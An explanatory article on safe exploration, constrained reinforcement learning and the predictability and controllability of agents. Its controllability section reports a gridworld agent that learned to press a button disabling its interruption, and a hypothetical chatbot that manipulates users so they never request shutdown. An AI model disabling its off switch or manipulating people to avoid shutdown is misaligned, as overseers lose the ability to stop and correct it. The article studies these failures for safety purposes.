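# Safe exploration and cooperation mechanisms in reinforcement learning agents

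## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, explores and meets other agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions without being shown the right ones. The agent tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and now use it to train language models that operate software.

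When an agent learns by trial and error, some of the trials do harm. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) point out in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* that the worst mistakes, such as a fatal injury, also end the learning. When several agents learn side by side, each may find that it does best by leaving the others worse off. Safe exploration methods aim to keep an agent within a stated limit during training as well as after it. Cooperation mechanisms change agents' rewards, their learning rules or the rules of interaction to make cooperation more likely. Whether such designs also make an agent easier to predict and correct depends on how these agents learn.

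### States, rewards and prediction errors

At each step the agent observes a state, for example its position on a grid. It takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state; the rule may give probabilities instead of naming a single action. Formally this is a Markov decision process, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. (A constrained version adds a separate count of costs, with a budget.)

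An agent that chased only the next reward would never take a detour. Its goal is therefore the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 after one step's delay and for about 3.5 after ten. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives one interpretation of γ, in which the task has a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of ending at each step. Distant rewards then deserve less weight because the task may end before the agent can collect them.

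Q-learning is a standard method for finding a policy with a high return. The agent keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best action every time after that. It corrects the estimate after each step:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + ηδ

The first line gives the prediction error, δ, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′, minus the agent's old estimate, Q(s, a). The learning rate η determines how far the estimate moves. If the old estimate was 10, the step brought a reward of −1, and the best next action is worth 20, then with γ = 0.9 the error is −1 + 18 − 10 = 7. With η = 0.1, the estimate rises from 10 to 10.7. Over many repetitions, the effect of a reward or a disaster spreads back to the estimates for the states that lead up to it.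 Neuroscientists have long linked a similar error signal to dopamine cells in the brain. When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network estimates the values.

### Exploration, and a walk beside a cliff

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can get stuck on the first decent option it finds. In Jensen's simulation of a grid with two goals, worth 20 and 50, agents that make some random moves can be more likely to find the better one. Exploration means taking actions whose consequences are uncertain, either by chance or in order to learn, and the two textbook methods both rely on chance.

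Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent picks uniformly at random among all its actions with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Softmax choice grades the randomness by value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the sum runs over every available action b, and τ is the temperature. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at τ = 1 and 98% of the time at τ = 0.25. When an epsilon-greedy agent explores at random, it is as likely to pick a move it already rates as disastrous as a harmless one. Softmax makes the disastrous move unlikely, but only after the agent has learned its low value, usually by making the move.

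Even a small amount of random exploration can make an accident likely over many steps. Suppose an agent walks 50 steps along a path with a cliff on one side. It can move forward, back, away from the edge or over the edge, and it prefers to move forward, which is always safe. On 10% of steps, it picks one of the four moves at random. Its chance of stepping over the edge is 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 per step, so its chance of surviving all 50 steps is 0.975⁵⁰, or about 0.28. About 72% of walks therefore end in a fall, assuming the agent stays beside the edge throughout. An overseer who inspected only the preferred action in each state would find nothing wrong. Cutting random moves to 1% of steps reduces falls to about 12% of walks, but the agent then explores a tenth as often.

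What the agent learns from such falls depends on the update rule. In Jensen's "cliffworld", the reward is −1 for each step, −100 for walking off the cliff and +50 for reaching the goal. With 30% random moves during training, a Q-learning agent learned to walk right along the edge. The "max" in its update calculates future rewards as if the agent will play perfectly from the next step onward, which leaves out its future random moves. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, and it learned to stay away from the edge.

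Neither rule prevents the falls from which an agent learns. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two of the better algorithms of the day, A2C and Rainbow, on a small island where a robot breaks if it enters the water. The robot received a reading of its distance from the water at every step. Both algorithms found the route to the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. More tuning would not have fixed this, because nothing in either algorithm used the reading.

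Developers now train language-model agents in the same loop. The model is the policy, and a tool call, such as a web search or a database query, is an action. *SENTINEL* (2026) reports that developers reward either the finished task or the steps along the way. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this loop with earlier training, which scored a single reply at a time.

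### Several learners in one environment

A Markov game extends the set-up to more than one agent. In the standard definition, given by Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on what all the agents do together. Each agent still pursues its own expected return, but its environment now changes as the other agents learn, so an action that earned a high reward before may not do so again. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the best policy if it samples every action in every state infinitely often, but this guarantee assumes a fixed environment, so it no longer holds when a second agent is learning.

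Piche and colleagues mention a real-world case in which crawlers collecting training data for language models all converged on small code-hosting websites. Together they knocked some of the sites offline, which could happen without anyone intending it.

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of this kind of problem. It is a Markov game with a single state, so its payoffs fit in one table. Two agents, A and B, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each cell lists A's payoff followed by B's.

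| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore scores more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so two agents who reason correctly get 1 each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other would average only 2.5 each, which is still less than they would get by both cooperating. In repeated play, each agent can respond to the other's last move, but ordinary reinforcement learning still tends to drift to defection. Piche and colleagues found the same drift in language models.

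### Predictability and controllability

An agent's overseer, the person or team responsible for it, wants to know what the agent will do and whether it will do something else when told to. These are different properties, each with a fairly exact definition.

Predictability is how well an overseer can forecast what the agent will do, or bound the chance that it leaves a named set of behaviours. For the forecasting half, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) measures unpredictability as the error that remains when the best available forecaster has done its work:

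unpredictability = minimum, over forecasters f in F, of E[score(f's forecast, outcome)]

F is the set of forecasters that the overseer can run with its limited data, time and computing power. An agent may therefore be predictable to a well-equipped laboratory but not to a customer. The score is a penalty, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A forecast that is certain and correct scores 0. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, no forecaster can do better than 0.21 on average, however much computing power it uses.

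The expected penalty depends on which outcome the overseer is forecasting. For the cliff walker's next step, the best forecast is a 2.5% chance of a fall, and the expected penalty is about 0.024. For the whole walk, the best forecast is 72% and the expected penalty is about 0.20, nearly as high as for the coin. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges a limitation of this measure: a system that fails every time is perfectly predictable.

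Bounding works differently. The overseer names a set of acceptable behaviours and a length of time, and asks for a number p such that

P(agent leaves the set within T steps) ≤ p

For the cliff walker, if the set is "stays on the ground" and the time is 50 steps, p must be at least 0.72. Such a bound suits agents whose individual actions nobody can forecast, or would want to forecast, such as a model that writes original text. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) aims to measure how well users feel they can predict a system. This feeling can be mistaken, and it differs from both a forecast and a bound.

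Controllability is how reliably an overseer's instructions, corrections and interruptions change the agent's behaviour as intended. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make this exact for one instruction, the request to shut down. An agent is obedient if

P(agent shuts down | do(human requests shutdown)) = 1

The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, whatever the agent did beforehand to prevent it. Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. If it manipulated its users so well that none of them ever asked it to stop, it would never have disobeyed anyone, and so it would satisfy a definition without the "do".

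The definition extends to a longer list of instructions, where the agent's controllability is its lowest probability of behaving as intended under any one of them. The list must include instructions that call for different behaviour. Otherwise, a switched-off machine would count as fully controllable if every instruction told it to stop.

An agent that obeys shutdown requests can still be unsafe. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent leaves the human no worse off in expectation if two other conditions hold. The human must ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and shutdown itself must do no harm on average, which rules out an agent that has made itself indispensable.

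An agent can be predictable or controllable without being both. Leike and colleagues built a warehouse corridor with a tile that has a 50% chance of halting the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button off the direct route that disables the halting. A2C learned to take the detour and press the button. Anyone who had watched it train could have predicted the detour, but the interruption no longer worked. Rainbow, on the same grid with the same rewards, was indifferent to interruption, though this depended on a small change to how the program recorded an interrupted move. One toy corridor doesn't show how often trained agents disable their off switches, but it does show that an agent can behave competently and regularly even when a stop command has no effect on it.

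The opposite case would be an agent that moves in one of four directions at random at each step but always stops when told to. Its path can't be predicted, even though it can always be stopped. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a general method of interruption in which an operator wraps any policy and can replace its chosen action with one from a separate interruption policy. The probability that an override succeeds grows towards 1 during training. However, interruptions can change what the agent later learns.

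*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* approvingly quotes researchers who hold that human control requires predictability. This view is partly right. A stop command works without any forecast, but the overseer still has to know when to give it. Carey and Everitt observe that the more a human knows about an agent's future policy, the fewer shutdown requests the human needs to make to be safe. An overseer with poor forecasts will tend to give the command too late or all the time.

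Psychologists use "controllability" in another sense, to mean how far an outcome depends on the learner's own action. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) defines it by comparing the probability of the outcome if the learner acts with its probability if the learner does not. When the two are equal for every possible act, the learner has no control. In the founding experiment, Seligman and Maier gave one group of dogs a panel that ended each shock. Each dog in another group was paired with a dog from the first and received the same shocks for the same length of time, but could do nothing to end them. The dogs were later placed in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping over a low hurdle. Those that had been unable to end the earlier shocks failed to learn to escape, while the others learned well.

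Outcome controllability, then, is the learner's hold on its world, whereas controllability is the overseer's hold on the learner. They can pull against each other. In the warehouse corridor the button cuts the chance of interruption from one half to zero, which gives the agent more outcome controllability and takes controllability away from the overseer. (Mahajan and Seymour report yet another usage, due to Gehring and Precup, which calls an action controllable when its prediction errors are small on average. That comes closer to asking how well the agent can predict its environment.)

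The claim under examination is that safe exploration and cooperation mechanisms make reinforcement learning agents more predictable and more controllable. It has three premises:

1. Limits on exploration shrink the set of possible behaviours, so the overseer has less to forecast.
2. Cooperation mechanisms make agents' conduct toward others regular.
3. Both leave the overseer able to correct the agent.

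The first two, if true, are reasons to expect predictability. Controllability depends on the third, which needs separate evidence because an agent can behave predictably without being controllable. A2C, for example, consistently took a detour that led to the button.

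## What safe exploration means and why it needs prior knowledge

Researchers use "safe exploration" to refer to several different limits on how an agent explores. Whether an overseer has less to forecast depends on which limits apply. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a widely cited statement of the problem. Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

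Amodei and colleagues wrote that engineers at the time could often get by with hard-coded rules. A robot helicopter that came too close to the ground, for example, would drop its learned policy and climb. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues thought a more general method should be possible, because a little knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger, but an agent that starts with no knowledge lacks even that.

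### Four definitions

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety by whether the agent can get back. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other and so can recover from every mistake. A helicopter that has crashed can't. The strictest rule would be never to enter a state from which return is impossible, but Moldovan and Abbeel thought this too restrictive, since some unlucky sequence of events could almost always break the machine. They settled for a probability. A policy is δ-safe if, when the operator recalls the agent at time T,

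P(agent gets home from wherever it is at time T) ≥ δ

The probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. It is defined for a whole policy rather than a single action, because the same action in the same state can be part of a policy that usually gets the agent home or one that never does.

A high δ provides less safety than it appears to. With δ = 0.98, an agent that makes 50 trips with independent risks may have only a 36% chance of returning from all of them. δ gives an overseer the kind of bound needed for predictability, but it is a probability according to the agent's own beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the true chance of return may be much lower.

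Defining safety as the ability to return also leaves out harm to others, since a car that hits a pedestrian can still drive home. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration more broadly, as minimising harm from the learning process. It applies this definition to companies that advertise using data from self-driving cars already on the road to refine their software.

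A second approach covers any harm the designer can write as a constraint. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) requires every policy the agent follows during training, not only the last one, to satisfy the constraint. Their version allows no violation at any step, however improbable.

Other researchers accept some violations but keep them rare or limit their total. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint, from a limit on the expected total cost of an episode (one run of the task) to a limit that holds at every step with probability 1. The first limit is much looser. A budget of 0.1 expected falls per episode permits about 100 falls over 1,000 training episodes. But it also keeps the chance of a fall in any one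 episode to at most 10%, because the probability of at least one fall can't exceed the expected number of falls.

The fourth definition counts lost reward instead of violations:

regret(T) = expected reward of the best policy over T steps − expected reward of the agent

Regret is low if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. An agent that makes a fatal mistake early on keeps losing reward forever, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Low regret is therefore much harder to achieve when errors are permanent.

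### Safe training, safe results and the right reward

An agent can learn a safe policy after behaving very unsafely during training, as the island robot in *AI Safety Gridworlds* did. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as respecting safety constraints during learning, deployment or both, so a method can qualify even if its agent crashes throughout training. Many methods do nothing to prevent such crashes. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by live interaction under a limit on expected total cost. By their account, one has a proof of safety during training, five have a proof that applies only once learning has converged, and the other twelve have neither.

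Safe exploration is also distinct from robustness, which is how well an agent copes when conditions differ from those it trained in. A robot could learn to clean offices without breaking anything and still do damage on a factory floor. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) separates robust methods, which handle uncertainty or hostile disturbances, from safe methods, which satisfy explicit constraints, although both may plan for the worst case.

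A correct reward doesn't make exploration safe either. Amodei and colleagues class unsafe exploration among the failures that can occur even when the designer has specified exactly the right objective. If the cleaning robot's reward includes an enormous penalty for starting a fire, the robot may still put the mop in the outlet once, because it hasn't yet learned that this can start one. Conversely, a robot that never takes a dangerous step may still learn to cover messes with something it can't see through, if its reward counts only the messes it sees.

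García and Fernández sort safe reinforcement learning methods into two families. The first changes the objective, so that the agent maximises its worst-case return, trades expected return against a measure of risk, or maximises return subject to a constraint. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores. The designer may give the agent initial value estimates, demonstrations or a teacher, or use a risk measure to steer it away from some actions.

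Most methods that change the objective aim for a safe final policy, but García and Fernández observe that the agent typically keeps visiting dangerous states until it has estimated the new objective well enough to avoid them. The new objective may also fail to capture the danger. They describe a grid, due to Geibel and Wysotzki, in which reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and entering an error state gives 0 and ends the episode. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no more variance in its return than one that heads for the goals, so penalizing variance alone would give the agent no reason to avoid the error states.

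Changing the exploration process is the more direct remedy, but García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments an agent can't avoid every bad outcome without some knowledge from outside its own experience. Without that knowledge, it would have to visit a fatal state to learn that the state is fatal.

### The two doors

A small example makes the reasoning exact. An agent stands in front of two doors. In one possible world the left door is fatal, and in the other the right door is. Behind the safe door the agent earns a reward of 1 per step, and the worlds are otherwise identical. The argument has four premises:

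1. The agent's choice depends only on its program and its observations, apart from any coin it tosses.
2. Until a door opens, the program and the observations are the same in both worlds.
3. The agent must open a door.
4. The wrong door ends the agent's life, so it can't learn from the mistake.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the agent opens the left door with the same probability, q, in both worlds. Premise 3 implies that it opens the right door with probability 1 − q. Premise 4 rules out a second attempt, so its chance of dying is q in one world and 1 − q in the other. These add up to 1, so the agent has at least a 50% chance of dying in at least one world. If it doesn't choose randomly, it is certain to die in one of them. A better learning algorithm can't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. If there are ten doors and only one is safe, the agent's chance of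 surviving is at most one in ten in at least one world.

The conclusion rules out only a guarantee that holds in both worlds. A designer needs prior knowledge to have good reason to think the left door is fatal, but one who has it can set q to 0, and the agent will then die only in the world that the designer thinks unlikely.

Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar case. Their agent can reach a point from which the way home leads through one of two places, each equally likely to be the right one. A way home certainly exists, but they count the trip as unsafe because no single return policy works in both possible worlds.

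The doors also show how far the definitions can disagree. If premise 3 is dropped and the agent may stay outside, the rewards over T steps are roughly these:

| | Left door fatal | Right door fatal |
|---|---|---|
| **Opens left door** | dies, earns 0 | lives, earns T |
| **Opens right door** | lives, earns T | dies, earns 0 |
| **Stays outside** | lives, earns 0 | lives, earns 0 |

An agent that stays outside never violates a constraint against dying, but its regret is T in either world. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of only T/2, but it dies half the time. Even with a one-off penalty M for death, the coin toss has lower expected regret once T exceeds M, so asking for low regret over a long enough future favors the coin toss.

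### Agents that must try everything

Real environments seldom force a blind choice on the first step, so one might hope that a patient agent could learn its way around the dangers. Cohen and colleagues prove that this fails for agents with a certain ambition. They consider agents that can't rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and that are guaranteed to become optimal in all of them. The stronger version of this guarantee, strong asymptotic optimality, means that in every such environment

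V*(history so far) − V(history so far) → 0, with probability 1

V* is the value of the best policy from the agent's present position, and V is the value of the agent's own policy. Because the comparison starts from the present position, an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could from there. This standard is far easier to meet than low regret, which makes the theorem more striking.

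The theorem applies to any event. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which roughly means that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable chance to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. It is no loss to a chess program, but an autopilot that cannot destroy itself has lost most of what it could do.

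The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a situation keeps coming up, and the agent tries a certain course of action there only n times. There is a computable world, identical to the real one so far, in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would never discover this, so it wouldn't become optimal in that world, which contradicts the guarantee. (This step assumes that the real world doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, since the agent could then safely stop looking.) If one of the things the agent keeps trying destroys it with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.01, that is under 1% after 500 tries.

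One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though an asymptotically optimal agent would have. It bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

The theorem shows that an agent that keeps meeting opportunities for disaster can't both become optimal in every computable environment and reliably avoid disaster. To stay safe, it has to leave some possibilities untested, and something has to determine which ones. The theorem doesn't establish when disaster would occur, and it doesn't predict what will happen to ordinary trained agents, which don't come close to being optimal in every computable environment.

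A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible world and updates it on the evidence, so that choice depends on its starting probabilities. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% chance to the date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action on the first step is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, another attempt is worth less than 0.5, and the agent stops experimenting. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given their theorem. But it is reasonable only if the starting probabilities are, and the agent can't test them without taking the risk that they lead it to avoid.

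### Assumptions that escape the argument

An agent with good prior knowledge can explore cautiously without learning more slowly. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a Mars rover that started with a height map from orbital images, accurate to about a quarter of a metre. At δ = 0.98, the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much as an unconstrained explorer, which soon got stuck in a crater. Safe exploration methods rely on some mix of five assumptions to provide prior knowledge or remove the need for it. These assumptions are less likely to all hold for an agent in an open-ended setting, where its designers can't list the situations it will meet, than for a rover.

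Many methods start the agent in a region that the designers already know is safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a rover that starts in such a region and cautiously explores an unknown map. Yang and colleagues add that every permitted action must keep the agent inside the region, so that it never runs out of permitted actions. A drone high above the ground has such a region, because a person or a backup policy has time to rescue it. Open-ended agents can often have one too, such as a copy of a database that they can damage without consequence, but they usually have to work outside the copy to do anything useful.

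Moving outward safely requires the agent to judge places where it has never been. Yang and colleagues prove that it can't enlarge its region unless data from inside reduce its uncertainty about what lies outside, and they get this from smoothness, the assumption that similar actions in similar states have similar results:

distance between results ≤ L × distance between the state-action pairs

Suppose L = 2, and a throttle setting of 5 takes a vehicle to position 10. From the same starting point, a setting of 5.4 can't take it beyond 10.8, so if the cliff is at 11, the new setting is safe to try. Exploration may still stop short of places that are safe, and the agent usually can't cross an unsafe gap to reach another safe area. Smoothness is plausible for a vehicle on open ground, but much less so for software, where changing one character in a delete command may make it erase a different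 folder. An agent that works with software would need another measure of similarity, and it isn't obvious where it would get one.

In a simulator, an agent can make a fatal mistake, restart and learn from it. But the simulator's builder has to know which actions are fatal, or the agent will learn the wrong lesson, so this approach still needs prior knowledge, supplied by the builder instead of the agent. Yang and colleagues say that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots and self-driving cars. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would always be necessary, though an agent could learn about danger in simulation and then act more cautiously outside it. In open-ended work, this helps with hazards that the builder anticipated.

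A teacher who knows which door is fatal can tell the agent. People know more than a new agent about most everyday hazards, so assuming a knowledgeable teacher is fairly reasonable in many settings, but the agent may act too often or too fast for anyone to check. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when the agent is about to do it. Teachers also have to pay attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* discusses two accidents with self-driving vehicles and attributes both mainly to people's lack of engagement with a safety feature, not to how the feature worked.

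Finally, the agent may be free to open neither door. Waiting is realistic for many digital tasks, where an agent can leave a file alone, but less so for a car in traffic. Yang and colleagues exclude this option by assuming that an agent can't stop once it has begun a task. Amodei and colleagues point out that even a sudden halt may not be passive if a robot is carrying a heavy box. Where waiting is safe, the agent still learns nothing about the doors by doing it, so it needs a teacher or another source of information before it can go through one.

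## Cost budgets, worst cases and pessimism

A designer who knows something about the dangers still has to build that knowledge into the agent. One way is to put a limit on harm inside the learning objective. At each step the agent then receives a reward r and a separate cost c, which counts harm, for example 1 for each collision. In a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

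maximise J_r(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to J_c(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is the budget and E is an average over runs of the policy.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a return of 10 and a cost of 4, or a slow route, with a return of 6 and a cost of 1. Each route gives the same result every time, and the budget limits the average cost to 2. If the robot takes the fast route in a share p of its runs, its average cost is 1 + 3p and its average return is 6 + 4p. The budget limits p to ⅓, so the best policy takes the fast route one time in three, for an average return of 7.33. This policy meets the budget, but a third of its runs cost 4, twice the allowed average. A limit of 2 on every run would rule out the fast route and lower the return to 6.

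The average limit also makes the robot harder to forecast. Without a budget it would always take the fast route, and with a limit on every run it would always take the slow one. Under the average limit it chooses at random, so even the best forecast of its route has an expected Brier penalty of about 0.22, compared with 0 in the other two cases. This counts against the premise that limits on exploration leave the overseer with less to forecast. The average limit still provides a loose bound, as the earlier budget for falls did. At most half the runs can have a cost of 4 or more.

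### Charging a price for harm

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a price, λ, known as the Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price, with a learning rate η:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. It rises while the cost is over budget and can fall once the policy is safely conservative.

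In the example, the fast route is worth 10 − 4λ and the slow route 6 − λ, leaving out a shared constant, so they are equally good at λ = 4/3. A designer who set a fixed penalty by hand would probably miss this value. The robot always takes the fast route with a penalty of 1 and the slow route with a penalty of 2. Stating a budget avoids having to guess the exchange rate between deliveries and collisions.

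But finding the right λ takes time, and the agent can do harm in the meantime. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the robot always takes whichever route is currently worth more. The fast route is 2 over budget, so λ rises by 0.2 per round, and the robot takes the fast route for seven rounds until λ reaches 1.4. It then settles into a cycle of one fast round for every two slow ones. In the long run, the robot takes the fast route exactly a third of the time, as it should, but each round's policy is either over budget or slower than it needs to be.

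Real training runs have the same problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute violations during training to oscillation and overshoot in the multiplier. The standard update responds only to the excess cost that has built up over time. They added terms for the current excess and its rate of change, as engineers do in industrial controllers. This gave better results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

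Oscillation is still a problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller to reduce it, so far tested only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a multiplier that responds late, penalising too little at first and then too much. Using a neural network to set a different multiplier for each state makes this worse, which is a problem for designers who want a limit to hold in every state.

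An overseer can also change the budget. Cutting it from 2 to 1.5 lowers the robot's best share of fast runs from a third to a sixth. But the robot's behaviour changes only after more training, so this is much slower than a stop command.

Some methods don't use a Lagrange multiplier. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) improve the policy's safety in small increments and prove that the policy converges to the safe set. As with most Lagrangian methods, the guarantee covers only the policy that training converges to.

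### Tails and worst cases

A method can lower the average cost without making the worst runs much better. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training on a simulated driving task. Agents trained with a standard Lagrangian method had an average cost of 16.65, and one run in ten cost 51 or more. Agents trained without any constraint had an average cost of 19.88, and one run in ten cost 52 or more, so the method barely improved the bad runs. With the controller from Stooke and colleagues, the average fell to 13.72, but the worst 1% of runs cost at least 83, compared with 68 for the unconstrained agents.

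*Saute RL* adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so that the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. The method's average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of its runs had zero cost.

Designers can also change what the limit applies to. The strictest choice is the worst-case value:

worst-case cost of π = max of the total cost over all runs possible under π

A robust decision problem takes the worst case over models instead of runs. The designer names a set F of plausible models of the environment, and the limit becomes

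max over f in F of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

The cost is still an average within each model, so this protects against being wrong about the environment but not against bad luck. Applying the same idea to reward means maximising the lowest expected return over F.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the average and the worst case. At level α, it is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs:

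CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(0, C − z)]/α }

C is the total cost of a run, and the best z is the cost at which the worst fraction α of runs begins. CVaR is the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. For the delivery robot, a CVaR limit of 2 allows the fast route in a fraction α/3 of runs.

| What must stay within 2 | Fast runs | Return | What the designer must supply besides the cost and budget |
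|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 in 3 | 7.33 | Nothing more |
| Average cost of the worst half of runs | 1 in 6 | 6.67 | The level α and a reliable picture of the tail |
| Average cost, if the fast route might cost 11 | 1 in 10 | 6.40 | A set of plausible models |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of runs | 1 in 30 | 6.13 | The level α and a reliable picture of the tail |
| Cost of every run | None | 6.00 | A list of which runs are possible |

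The extra inputs can be hard to provide. If random disturbances could push a robot anywhere, however improbably, every policy has the same worst case, so the worst-case criterion can't choose between them. A set of models needs to be large enough to include the real environment, but one that is too large may rule out every policy. CVaR requires good data on rare events. At α = 0.01, a thousand runs provide only ten examples of the tail, and an agent that learns about the tail from experience must have accidents to do so. In *Saute RL*, a Lagrangian method using CVaR cut the average cost to 1.02, but 1% of runs still cost 39 or more.

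### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

A robust limit can hold throughout training if the agent starts with a large set of plausible models and narrows it as data come in. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, build an algorithm on this idea. The agent knows the reward and cost of each action in each state, but not how its actions change the state. It also starts with at least one policy that is known to be within budget. It then proceeds as follows:

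1. It fits a model to its data. For each state and action, the model gives a predicted next state, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. Any model whose predictions stay within a set multiple of σ from μ counts as plausible.
2. It calculates each policy's expected cost under the worst plausible model, and rules out the policy if this exceeds d.
3. Among the remaining policies, it runs the one that promises to take it through the most uncertain states and actions.
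4. It adds the results to its data. As the uncertainty shrinks, the worst plausible costs fall and more policies become available.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops seeking information and starts seeking reward, under the same limit.

In the practical version of the algorithm, the last step is

maximise, over π and f in F, J_r(π, f) subject to max over f′ in F of J_c(π, f′) ≤ d

The agent uses two models, the best plausible one for reward and the worst plausible one for cost. Suppose the budget is 2, and a policy's return could be anywhere from 5 to 9 and its cost from 1 to 3. The agent values the policy at 9 but isn't allowed to try it, because its cost could be 3. If data from safer policies narrow the cost to between 1.2 and 1.8, the agent may try it. If the return then turns out to be only 5, the agent has wasted an episode but stayed within its budget. Optimism about reward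 is therefore acceptable, but optimism about cost could lead the agent to exceed its budget.

The information-seeking phase matters because the best policy may be one that the agent can't yet show to be safe. An agent that pursued only reward might never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the budget. The proof uses the fact that if the real environment is among the plausible models, the real cost can't exceed the worst plausible cost. Most of the assumptions ensure that it is among them. The environment must be smooth, its random disturbances must follow a normal distribution, and its complexity must be below a known bound. They also prove that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy, but only among those it can reach by safe steps from where it started.

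In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole on a moving cart, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the predicted next state and ignored the uncertainty did incur costs, which is good evidence that ActSafe avoided them because of its pessimism.

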